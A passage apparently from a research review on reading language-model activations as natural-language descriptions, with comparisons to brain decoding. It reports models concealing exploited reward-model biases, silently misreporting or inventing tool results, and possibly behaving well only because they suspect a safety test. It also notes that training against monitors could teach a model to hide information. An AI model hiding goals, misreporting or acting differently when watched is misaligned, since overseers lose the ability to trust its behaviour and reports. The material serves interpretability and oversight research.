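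This result comes close to meeting the strict standard for privileged information, which counts only what prompting the target model can't elicit. It also answers the objection that a verbalizer merely recovers the text, since Qwen had the whole text and did worse. But the verbalizer was trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, which may have taught it to notice such attributes. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Qwen trained to write the same summaries from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred all three attributes from the text much better than Qwen did, so the text contained information about them that Qwen failed to use.

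*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* adds a test with vectors that no text produced. It combines activations into analogies, as one might subtract France from Paris and add Italy to get Rome. The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizer had no input to recover, but it could succeed by naming whatever word the combined vector resembles most.

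Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. They repeated their tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement, and results on all of them improved greatly in the first 100. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words that the researchers had trained models to conceal, and concepts that they had added to the activations. Reconstruction also kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period, or a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had answered without writing out its reasoning. This is probably because space in the description is limited. If the method for solving a problem explains little of the variance, words that explain more will replace it.

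Scores on a third group of tests stopped improving early. In one test, a symbol marked the right answer to 30 multiple-choice questions and then a wrong answer to the next. The test measured whether the descriptions could distinguish cases where the symbol had misled Qwen from cases where Qwen would have been wrong anyway. Neither longer training nor changes to the method helped. The activation may not contain information about what Qwen would have done without the symbol.

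### Attempts to make descriptions more truthful

An obvious remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the text and with four continuations that Qwen had written, and give it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. They added this to the reconstruction reward as

$$\beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}$$

with $\beta$ set so that the new term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the verbalizer stopped committing itself. The Korean event turned into an academic announcement in a "likely university setting". Restricting the reward to a final 50 rounds improved accuracy substantially and kept most of the detail, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

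The judge gives no credit for claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. It would also have penalised the description of the couplet for misquoting the line, but would have rewarded the prediction of a rabbit if the continuations contained one. This reward makes descriptions more reliable about the text, which a reader usually has anyway. The experiment doesn't test whether it also makes claims about the model more reliable.

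In Dingeto's experiments, rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims did not change the share of claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward went up because the verbalizer packed its sentences differently. Dingeto therefore trained the target model itself to keep chosen facts easy to decode, using small linear predictors that read those facts from its activations during training. On the artificial texts, new verbalizers then stated the facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia 160M, a small language model pretrained on real text, a verbalizer stated them correctly only 44 to 46% of the time. A probe could still separate its true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training.

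This loses much of the method's appeal, because someone has to choose the facts in advance and the target model has to be trained for the purpose, so it can't be used to read an existing model as it is. Reconstruction may also be unreliable for catching lies. When Dingeto edited descriptions to maximise the reconstruction score while keeping a false claim, about 87% of the penalty for the falsehood disappeared.

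### Pictures instead of sentences

The description need not be text. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) turns each activation at one layer of a small language model, LFM3-1.7B, into a 32 × 32 pixel picture in 32 colours. A second network rebuilds the activation from the picture, and the language model continues its computation from the rebuilt activation. An extra term in the training loss pulls the pictures towards 1,613 symbols for everyday concepts, depending on how strongly an activation matches each concept.

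Passing the activations through pictures did little harm by itself, raising the model's perplexity from 19.5 to 20.8. Making the pictures recognisable raised it to 26.2, and retraining the later layers lowered it only to 24.5. The pictures least resembled their symbols where the extra term had no effect, and looked like noise there.

Even recognisable pictures carried information that a viewer couldn't see. When Furuichi and Tan changed 1% of the pixels to random colours at the positions with the clearest pictures, similarity to the symbol fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, but perplexity rose from 41 to 84. The visible content also had some influence. Replacing the picture at "the" in "My favorite animal is the" with a symbol for milk changed the model's top prediction from "elephant" to "milk". Across 72 such replacements, the word for the new picture ranked first in 14 and reached the top ten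 in 37.

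## Testing readings of beliefs the model does not state

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a safety test like the one in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown. In one run, the model decided against blackmail and never wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to its activations, one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

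If the model did suspect a test, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one. Researchers call an unstated suspicion of this kind unverbalized evaluation awareness, and a model's written output may be becoming a less reliable way to detect it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

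Most of the tests of verbalizers described so far had a known answer, such as a secret word or a fact about the input text, but there is no record of when Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. The source of a prompt is a poor substitute, because a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request or suspect a real user of testing it. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, because the question may lead it to notice clues it had missed, and it may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had to rely on indirect evidence.

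### Changing what the model should believe

One can't observe the belief, but one can change things that should strengthen or weaken it and check whether the readings change accordingly. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript was flagged if any of its descriptions expressed awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

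The grading was fairly generous. A description counted as awareness of being tested if it mentioned a question in the style of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, though a model may recognise that style without believing it is being tested. A description that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam did not count.

The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of people at Anthropic using Claude for coding, and the researchers took this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated any awareness of being tested. The model stated such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

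A noise floor based on 50 transcripts is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for two out of 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate only slightly above 5% could still be noise. Both false alarms came from conversations about designing evaluations, so the method seems to have detected the topic of the conversation rather than a suspicion the model had about it.

Telling evaluation prompts from ordinary ones is not very hard. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes distinguished them with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models tested, and that a control with random probes did not explain the result. The probes were trained on labels for where each prompt came from, not for what the model believed. An NLA could likewise be responding to the kind of prompt rather than to a belief.

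In the second experiment, the researchers kept the prompts unchanged and steered the model. They took the difference in activations between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a matching control, then added or subtracted this vector at every layer. On all six evaluations, the readings rose when they steered towards test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. This happened even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two multiple-choice benchmarks on which the model never said it was being tested.

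Differences in prompt wording can't explain this. But the vector went into every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so a description could mention a test because of the vector itself, even if the model's belief hadn't changed.

Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were no larger than the noise. The rewriting changed the text as well as whatever the model believed, so a verbalizer that only recovered the text might have produced the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less of a risk for an NLA, which receives a single activation and has little context to reason from. Comparing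 the readings with those of a reader given only the text would test this more directly.

It would be surprising for readings with no connection to the model's belief to move in the right direction in all three experiments. But the percentages don't measure how strongly or how often the model believes it is being tested. Suppose that each description expresses awareness with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of flagging a transcript after $n$ descriptions is then

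$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 0.5%, the method flags 22% of transcripts with 50 descriptions and 39% with 100. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample, even when the model is the same.

Readings can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, partly because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often misses the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement contained no sign of awareness. The researchers recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. A reading of zero is not good evidence that the model suspects nothing.

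### Editing the description

These experiments don't show whether the model uses the information in a description. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a few words and used the reconstructor $R$ to turn the original description $z$ and the edited one $z'$ back into activations. They then steered the model with the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

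The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Taking the difference removes errors that the two reconstructions have in common.

For the couplet about a carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and steered only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Because the edited description contains the word "mouse", the steering vector may simply have made the model more likely to write that word.

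A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did mention that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the token that closes the formula, averaged the vectors from five descriptions, and steered at that token alone. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it had without steering, and more often than when steered with a random vector. It still always answered with a number.

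Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, so the vector can't have worked by promoting the answer's own word. The random vector makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The evidence comes from one artificial prompt under particular conditions.

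The researchers also tried a more demanding intervention on the couplet, replacing the activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description rather than adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The intervention may have failed on Opus because the NLA was at the wrong layer, the plan was spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

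A successful edit shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects the model in the expected way. It doesn't show that the original description was true, because the reconstructor might do this just as well from a false description. A good control would be to edit a claim known to be false, such as one of the lines of verse that the NLA made up, and see whether the model responds as readily.

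### Agreement with other methods

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. One prompt contained an obvious clue, the word "vodka", but "Russian" appeared in descriptions of earlier tokens, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They also counted mentions of languages in the NLA descriptions for five such transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

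This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They later found such data, which supports their explanation of the behaviour but doesn't confirm that the model held a belief about the user. Training on this data could have given the model only a tendency to write Russian, which a verbalizer might still describe as a belief.

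In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

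They checked this with an attribution graph, a trace through learned features like the one for the Dallas prompt. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's 92 did. This supports the claim about the calculation but doesn't test whether the model was aware of misreporting anything, the question that matters most for safety.

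Agreement also doesn't show that the NLA was needed to find these explanations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) re-examined the published cases, including the Russian replies, the tool result and the couplet, and found that Claude Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the study's four authors had also worked on the NLA paper. A verbalizer with similar knowledge could in principle make the same guesses, and agreement with other methods would then show only that it had guessed well.

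### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help investigate a model with a known secret. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it did so.

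An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon; listing the model's odd habits was not enough.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents can find the root cause | No reliable gain |
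| First stage only, with the invented documents | No gain, because searching already works well | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

Agents with all the training data did worse than agents with only the first-stage data, because they mostly searched the later data and missed the documents about the Oxford study. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to reward-model bias, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

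The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through included particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Bazzani and Mossing encountered a similar problem on Qwen3 8B. For six of their models with secret words, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from earlier layers than from the layer they had trained it on. Giving an NLA activations from 28 layers at once improved its results on these models.

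An auditing agent is scored on its final report, so it can succeed by ignoring many false descriptions and following up one useful hint. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the descriptions are faithful, and the distinction Šekrst and Geld draw between identifying an activation and explaining it applies here too.

The answer may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained information about the documents on the Oxford study, even though its later training data did not include them. It might recognise a chocolate recipe from an activation and add the explanation about reward models itself.

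The difference between layers is some evidence that the verbalizer needed more than a recognisable bias to mention reward models. If recognising a bias were enough, the NLAs for the later layer should also have mentioned reward models, assuming that all the NLAs started from the same weights. A better test would be to apply the successful NLA to activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same chocolate recipes.

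### Behaviour that nobody planted

Like finding a secret word, auditing a specially trained model may also be unusually easy, because the training often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues point out that when an ordinary model behaves strangely, the cause is usually in the prompt.

The researchers built an automated system to find such behaviour and work out its causes by editing prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. They turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools: an NLA, an activation oracle or a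 sparse autoencoder.

None of the tools improved the predictor's predictions for either Gemma or Qwen3 8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools changed some answers, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

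This test requires predicting what a model would do under different circumstances, and activations may not contain much information about that. A description could represent an activation accurately and still be useless for such predictions. But the negative result matters for readings of evaluation awareness, since a claim that the model behaved well *because* it suspected a test is a claim about what it would otherwise have done.

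### Five standards for a reading

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's internals, and argue that no single dimension is sufficient. They give specific recommendations for sparse autoencoders, circuits, probes and steering vectors. They give none for verbalizers, but one can extend the framework to them.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence for NLA readings |
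|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | NLAs don't score how important a claim is to the model's behaviour |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | FVE measures coverage of the activation, not the behaviour |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes of seed, settings or wording? | The audit depends on the layer, and the reward experiment on details of the prompt |
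| Causal validity | Is the identified information necessary, sufficient and specific? | Edits can change a rhyme or the choice of a number |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or correct the model? | No gain in predicting the effects of prompt edits, with language models in place of people |

Dingeto's test of individual claims doesn't measure attribution faithfulness either, because the target model might respond to a changed claim quite differently from the reconstructor.

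Instability is a particular problem for claims about what a model knows. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. They checked whether NLA descriptions suggested that Qwen knew the result was false. Some did, with phrases such as "mock license records". But the scores varied so much between NLAs trained with different random seeds that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

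The least explored part of causal validity is specificity. If $s(S,B)$ is the average effect on behaviour $B$ of intervening on the information $S$, Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

where the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose an edit changes the target behaviour by 40 percentage points and two controls by 10 each. Its specificity is then 40/60, or about 0.67.

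One could test a reading of evaluation awareness in the same way, by changing the description from "this is a test" to "this is a real user". If the reading is right, the edit should change behavior that depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested, but should not affect its arithmetic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of rhymes and rewards, but not of evaluation awareness.

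### A model that marks its suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning but to keep using the symbol in its answers. The symbol then shows, for each prompt, whether the model recognised an evaluation.

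The symbol's frequency depends on what the model is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally and 94% when the system prompt said this was an evaluation. When the system prompt said this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on almost every benchmark.

The researchers then used probes, the J-lens and an activation oracle to predict the symbol from earlier activations. They built all three on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each, measured just before the model starts to reason.

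| Prompts | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These scores, though modest, overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers used these same results to choose the best of ten probes, of 22 ways of reading the J-lens and of 18 ways of reading the oracle. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, so high scores there mean little. The original model, without the oracle's training, reached a median of 0.58 when the researchers chose its best version in the same way.

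The symbol is an imperfect label, though. It tends to appear on prompts where the original model wrote that it was answering a test question. It is slightly less likely to appear where the original model suspected that someone was testing its intentions, which is the suspicion relevant to the blackmail test. The extra training may also have changed how the model represents evaluations, which would put tools built on the original model at a disadvantage.

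Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs. Researchers could run the same test on an NLA built on the original Qwen3.5 27B and check whether its reading for each prompt agrees with that prompt's label.

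## How network activations differ from brain recordings and other signals

Donnelly and colleagues had to train a model to mark its suspicions because they had no other way to tell when it had them. Brains are much harder to read than language models in most respects, but neuroscientists can more easily check what they decode from brain activity. They can choose what a person sees or hears, compare the decoded text with it, and ask the person how well a description fits.

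### A story from a brain scanner

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, decoded stories from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures neural activity slowly and indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Three people listened to stories in the scanner, and for each person the researchers trained a model to predict the brain's response to a sequence of words. For a new recording, a language model proposes ways to continue the text so far. The response model predicts the brain activity each continuation would cause, and the decoder keeps the continuations whose predictions best match the recording.

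If $R$ is the recording and $s$ a sequence of words, Bayes' rule combines the two models:

$$P(s \mid R) \propto P(R \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The response model supplies the first factor and the language model the second. Suppose the recording is twice as probable if the person heard "I lit a cigarette" as if they heard "I got in my car", but the language model assigns the car sentence ten times the probability at that point in the story. The car sentence then comes out five times as probable overall, even though the recording favors the cigarette sentence. Brain decoders therefore have a version of the guessing problem that affects verbalizers. *Brain-CLIPLM*, which decodes text from electrical activity at the scalp, includes control comparisons to show that its output reflects more than the language model's predictions.

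In one passage of a test story, the narrator says that she is 23 and has no driving licence. One person's decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Fifty seconds earlier, the narrator had described a woman who washed dogs for a living and wanted to become a vet. For that passage, the three decoders' outputs described, respectively, someone with a PhD who wanted to teach a language, a former computer science student, and a teacher at an engineering school. The outputs matched the general subject of studies and jobs but left out the animals. The NLA for Qwen3 8B similarly identified a Korean event at a university but named the wrong universities. The decoders were less accurate on other passages. When the two women lit their cigarettes, one decoder produced text about a puff of smoke from a pipe, and another produced text about a needle filling with blood.

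In reading notes under the same title, Matuschak reports 16 hours of training data per person and a word error rate of 0.92 to 0.94. This rate is the number of words one would have to change, add or delete to recover the original, divided by the number of words in the original. A rate this high means almost every word was wrong, but Matuschak considers the figure misleading because the decoder is meant to recover the gist.

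The researchers also tested the decoder on stories people told silently to themselves, and *AI system reconstructs words from brain data* (The Decoder) reports results significantly above chance. But a decoder works only for the person whose recordings trained it, according to Doctrow's summary for the US National Institutes of Health, *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*. That person has to cooperate during training and can still resist afterwards. When people named animals or told themselves a different story while listening, the decoder could not recover what they heard.

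### Evolving a sentence to fit a scan

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded silent videos instead of speech. Six native Japanese speakers spent about 17 hours each on the experiments and watched 2,180 short clips, 72 of which served as the test set. Each person watched every test clip five times and, in separate sessions, recalled it five times with their eyes closed.

Online workers had written 20 English captions for each clip. A language model, DeBERTa-large, turned the captions into vectors, and Horikawa trained a linear map from a person's brain activity $x$ to the average vector for the clip:

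$$\hat f = Wx + b$$

The map is linear for much the same reason researchers prefer linear probes. A more powerful captioning model can write a plausible sentence from a list of objects, so its output might include relationships between the objects that were not in the brain activity.

The decoder then looks for the sentence whose own vector best matches the decoded one:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f(s), \hat f\big)$$

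Nobody can try every sentence, so the search builds one gradually, starting from a single meaningless placeholder. In each round, it masks or inserts words at random, has a second language model fill the gaps, and keeps the versions that match best. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a sentence.

To measure accuracy, Horikawa compared each sentence with the captions of the correct clip and 99 others. The correct clip was the best match about 50% of the time for clips people had just watched, and nearly 40% of the time for recalled clips in the most proficient people, compared with 1% by chance. These figures come from brain activity averaged over the five repetitions. Leaving out the brain's language areas barely changed the result for watched clips, so the decoder was probably not picking up words people silently said to themselves.

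A description could match well just because it contains the right words, even if the decoder captured nothing about who did what to whom. Horikawa therefore shuffled the words of each description in up to 1,000 ways. The shuffled descriptions still identified many clips, but they distinguished the correct clip from the others significantly less well than the originals did. Descriptions with only the nouns rearranged also did significantly worse. The original order matched the decoded vector better than any full shuffle did, but this is weaker evidence because the search had selected the description for that match. The identification test is fairer because it compared the descriptions with captions of the test clips, which the search never had access to.

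The word order may still have come from common sense about typical scenes. Horikawa acknowledges this and suggests testing unusual ones, such as a man biting a dog. When Horikawa trained the linear map on captions with shuffled words, the search produced incoherent strings, so the gap-filling model could not impose grammar by itself. The result also shows that the training captions strongly shape the output. Horikawa therefore calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction of what is in someone's mind.

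The method resembles an NLA, except that DeBERTa stays fixed throughout. Horikawa's search can exploit quirks in DeBERTa's vectors, but the two sides cannot develop a private code together.

### What a network makes easier

Researchers can save every number at every layer and token of a language model, with no measurement noise, so if a probe fails on an activation, the cause isn't a poor recording. By contrast, Horikawa's brain scanner took one image per second and divided the brain into cubes two millimetres wide, each containing a great many neurons. It registered a response only some seconds after the neural activity that caused it.

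A model that processes the same prompt twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers can therefore change one word or one vector and attribute any larger difference in the activations to that change. Brain recordings vary more between repetitions. Averaging five recordings with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, but the person's response may also change because they are more bored by the fifth repetition.

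The biggest advantage of activations is that researchers can **edit** them, which separates what a model uses from what a tool can only decode. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping J-lens vectors as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Neither brain decoder above involved intervening on the brain, so neither could show that a person relied on the decoded pattern.

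**Training data.** Horikawa had 2,108 training clips per person, while Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on about a million examples. Pooling data across people only partly closes this gap. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) combined nine datasets to get 723 participants and five million words, and accuracy was still rising with more data. Anyone running a language model can collect activations for five million words of any text they choose. This provides abundant activations paired with input texts, but not with correct descriptions.

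Researchers routinely copy a language model and train the copy to describe the original's activations, which nobody can do with a person's brain. The copy already handles vectors in much the same format, so the activations are easier for it to read. But it can also answer from knowledge it shares with the original instead of from the activations.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether perfect recordings and unlimited experiments are enough to understand a system. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, that included all 3,510 of its main transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Because engineers had designed the chip, Jonas and Kording knew that a good explanation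 would describe registers that hold numbers, an arithmetic unit that combines them, and a small set of circuits that fetches and decodes instructions.

First they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 each stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to general circuits, such as adders, that only one game needed while starting up, so the result doesn't show that the chip has transistors for a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

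Next they looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the pixel on the screen. They found some with a strong, tidy relationship to brightness, though they knew that none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting it. They also reduced the activity of the whole chip to six components. One closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Both variables are real and can be decoded, but finding them reveals little about how the chip computes.

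These failures resemble those of the probes that detected a property the model didn't use. But they don't show that complete access is useless, because Jonas and Kording made little use of what it allows. They disabled parts of the chip during the start of a whole game, which involves many computations at once. They acknowledge that the results would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or had known to search for an adder.

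Researchers who study language models can do the first of these by writing the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues isolated one step of a calculation by replacing 21 with 63 halfway through, and the answer changed to 133, as they had predicted. The equivalent on the chip would be to change the number in a register and predict the sum. But they needed a hypothesis about which steps the model would take, and those steps are easier to guess for arithmetic than for a decision about blackmail.

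Jonas and Kording could also compare their results with a textbook, which no one can do for a large language model. They recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known. Othello-GPT and the bracket models partly serve this purpose, because researchers know the rules those models have to follow but not how training implemented them.

### What a network makes harder

In mind captioning, the input is a video and the output is a sentence, so the description can't be copied from the input. A language model's input is usually text, and a verbalizer can recover some of it and guess the rest. This difference gives brain researchers an advantage, although a decoder that recovers only "knife" and "onion" from a scan could also guess that someone is cooking. Using inputs other than ordinary prose would reduce that advantage. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language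 Models* includes examples in which the J-lens shows that Sonnet 4.5 has recognised a face in an image, or the function of a protein from its amino acid sequence.

People can also judge a reading of their own brain activity. Horikawa's volunteers rated how well captions fitted what they had seen, and the descriptions decoded from each person's brain were closer to the captions that person had rated highly. After recalling a clip, they watched it again and rated how accurate and vivid their memory had been. No one can check a description of a model's activation in this way. A researcher can tell a model to think about citrus fruits, but the reading is partly meant to establish whether it did.

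Human testimony is also limited, because people report what they saw fairly accurately but are poor at reporting how they reached a decision. Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they picked. They compare this with language models whose explanations of how they added two numbers have little to do with how they did it. Researchers who build brain decoders benefit because they ask people only what they saw, whereas safety researchers mostly want to know how a model reached a decision.

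A model's reports about itself are less independent as evidence than a person's, because developers trained the model to give them. The same training also changes the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. After the training, the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. If a model's report matches a reading of its activations, the same training may have produced both.

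Training a model can also change the format that a tool was trained to decode. Dingeto used training to make chosen facts easier to decode, but a developer who penalised a model for suspicious readings might teach it to store the same information where the tool doesn't detect it. A person resisting Tang's decoder has to keep naming animals, and the researchers can tell that the decoding has failed because they know the story. A verbalizer would probably keep writing fluent descriptions after a model's format changed, which could hide the failure.

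Speech and ciphers are easier cases than network activations, because a message exists before anyone tries to decode it. In *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, Pasley, David and colleagues (2012) reconstructed sounds from electrode recordings in the brains of surgical patients and could compare them with what the patients had heard. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes four people who silently said one of seven words on cue, so the cue gave the correct answer and a random guess had a one in seven chance of matching it. Someone who breaks a cipher can likewise check the result against the sender's original, if it survives.

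An activation does not encode a sentence that someone wrote, so there is no original wording to check a description against. For the Dallas prompt, one description might mention a city in Texas and another a state whose capital comes next, and both could be accurate. Researchers therefore have to test each claim by what it predicts about the model.

### The J-space and the brain's global workspace

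One ambitious comparison between brains and language models concerns how information becomes available for general use. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, for example on vision or movement. Most of their information stays local, but a small part enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processors. A person can then report it, reason with it and act on it. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that describes how neurons might carry out this process.

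Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role. The experiments on reports, instructions and reasoning steps support this, as does evidence from the model's weights. J-lens vectors interact with the weights of earlier and later components more broadly than other vectors do, as we would expect if many parts of the model read and wrote in a common format.

They also acknowledge ways in which a transformer differs or may differ from the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate processors for different inputs. Its broadcast happens within one forward pass rather than through recurrent loops, in which activity returns to the regions that produced it. It is also unclear whether information enters the J-space through anything like ignition, the sudden, self-amplifying burst of widespread brain activity that occurs about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus strong enough to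 reach awareness. The response to a weaker stimulus dies away, and a stimulus exactly at the threshold can produce either response.

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment and ran further experiments in response to their questions. The table compares the two systems as Dehaene and Naccache describe them.

| | Brain's workspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | All or nothing | Settles abruptly on one reading of an ambiguous input |
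| Effect of a second task | Strong interference | Holding a concept in mind makes arithmetic moderately worse |
| Capacity | Usually estimated at 3 or 4 items | About 25 vectors, but only around six distinct ideas |
| Physical basis | Neurons with long-range connections, according to the theory | Directions in units that also carry other information |
| Activity over time | Recurrent loops sustain it | No activity of its own between inputs |

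Dehaene and Naccache consider the physical basis largely irrelevant to whether a machine can perform the same function. They take the lack of recurrence more seriously but suggest that it may be compensated for in two ways, because successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and the model reads its own output as it writes. However, within a transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token that the model has written, so most of what the late layers computed never reaches the early ones.

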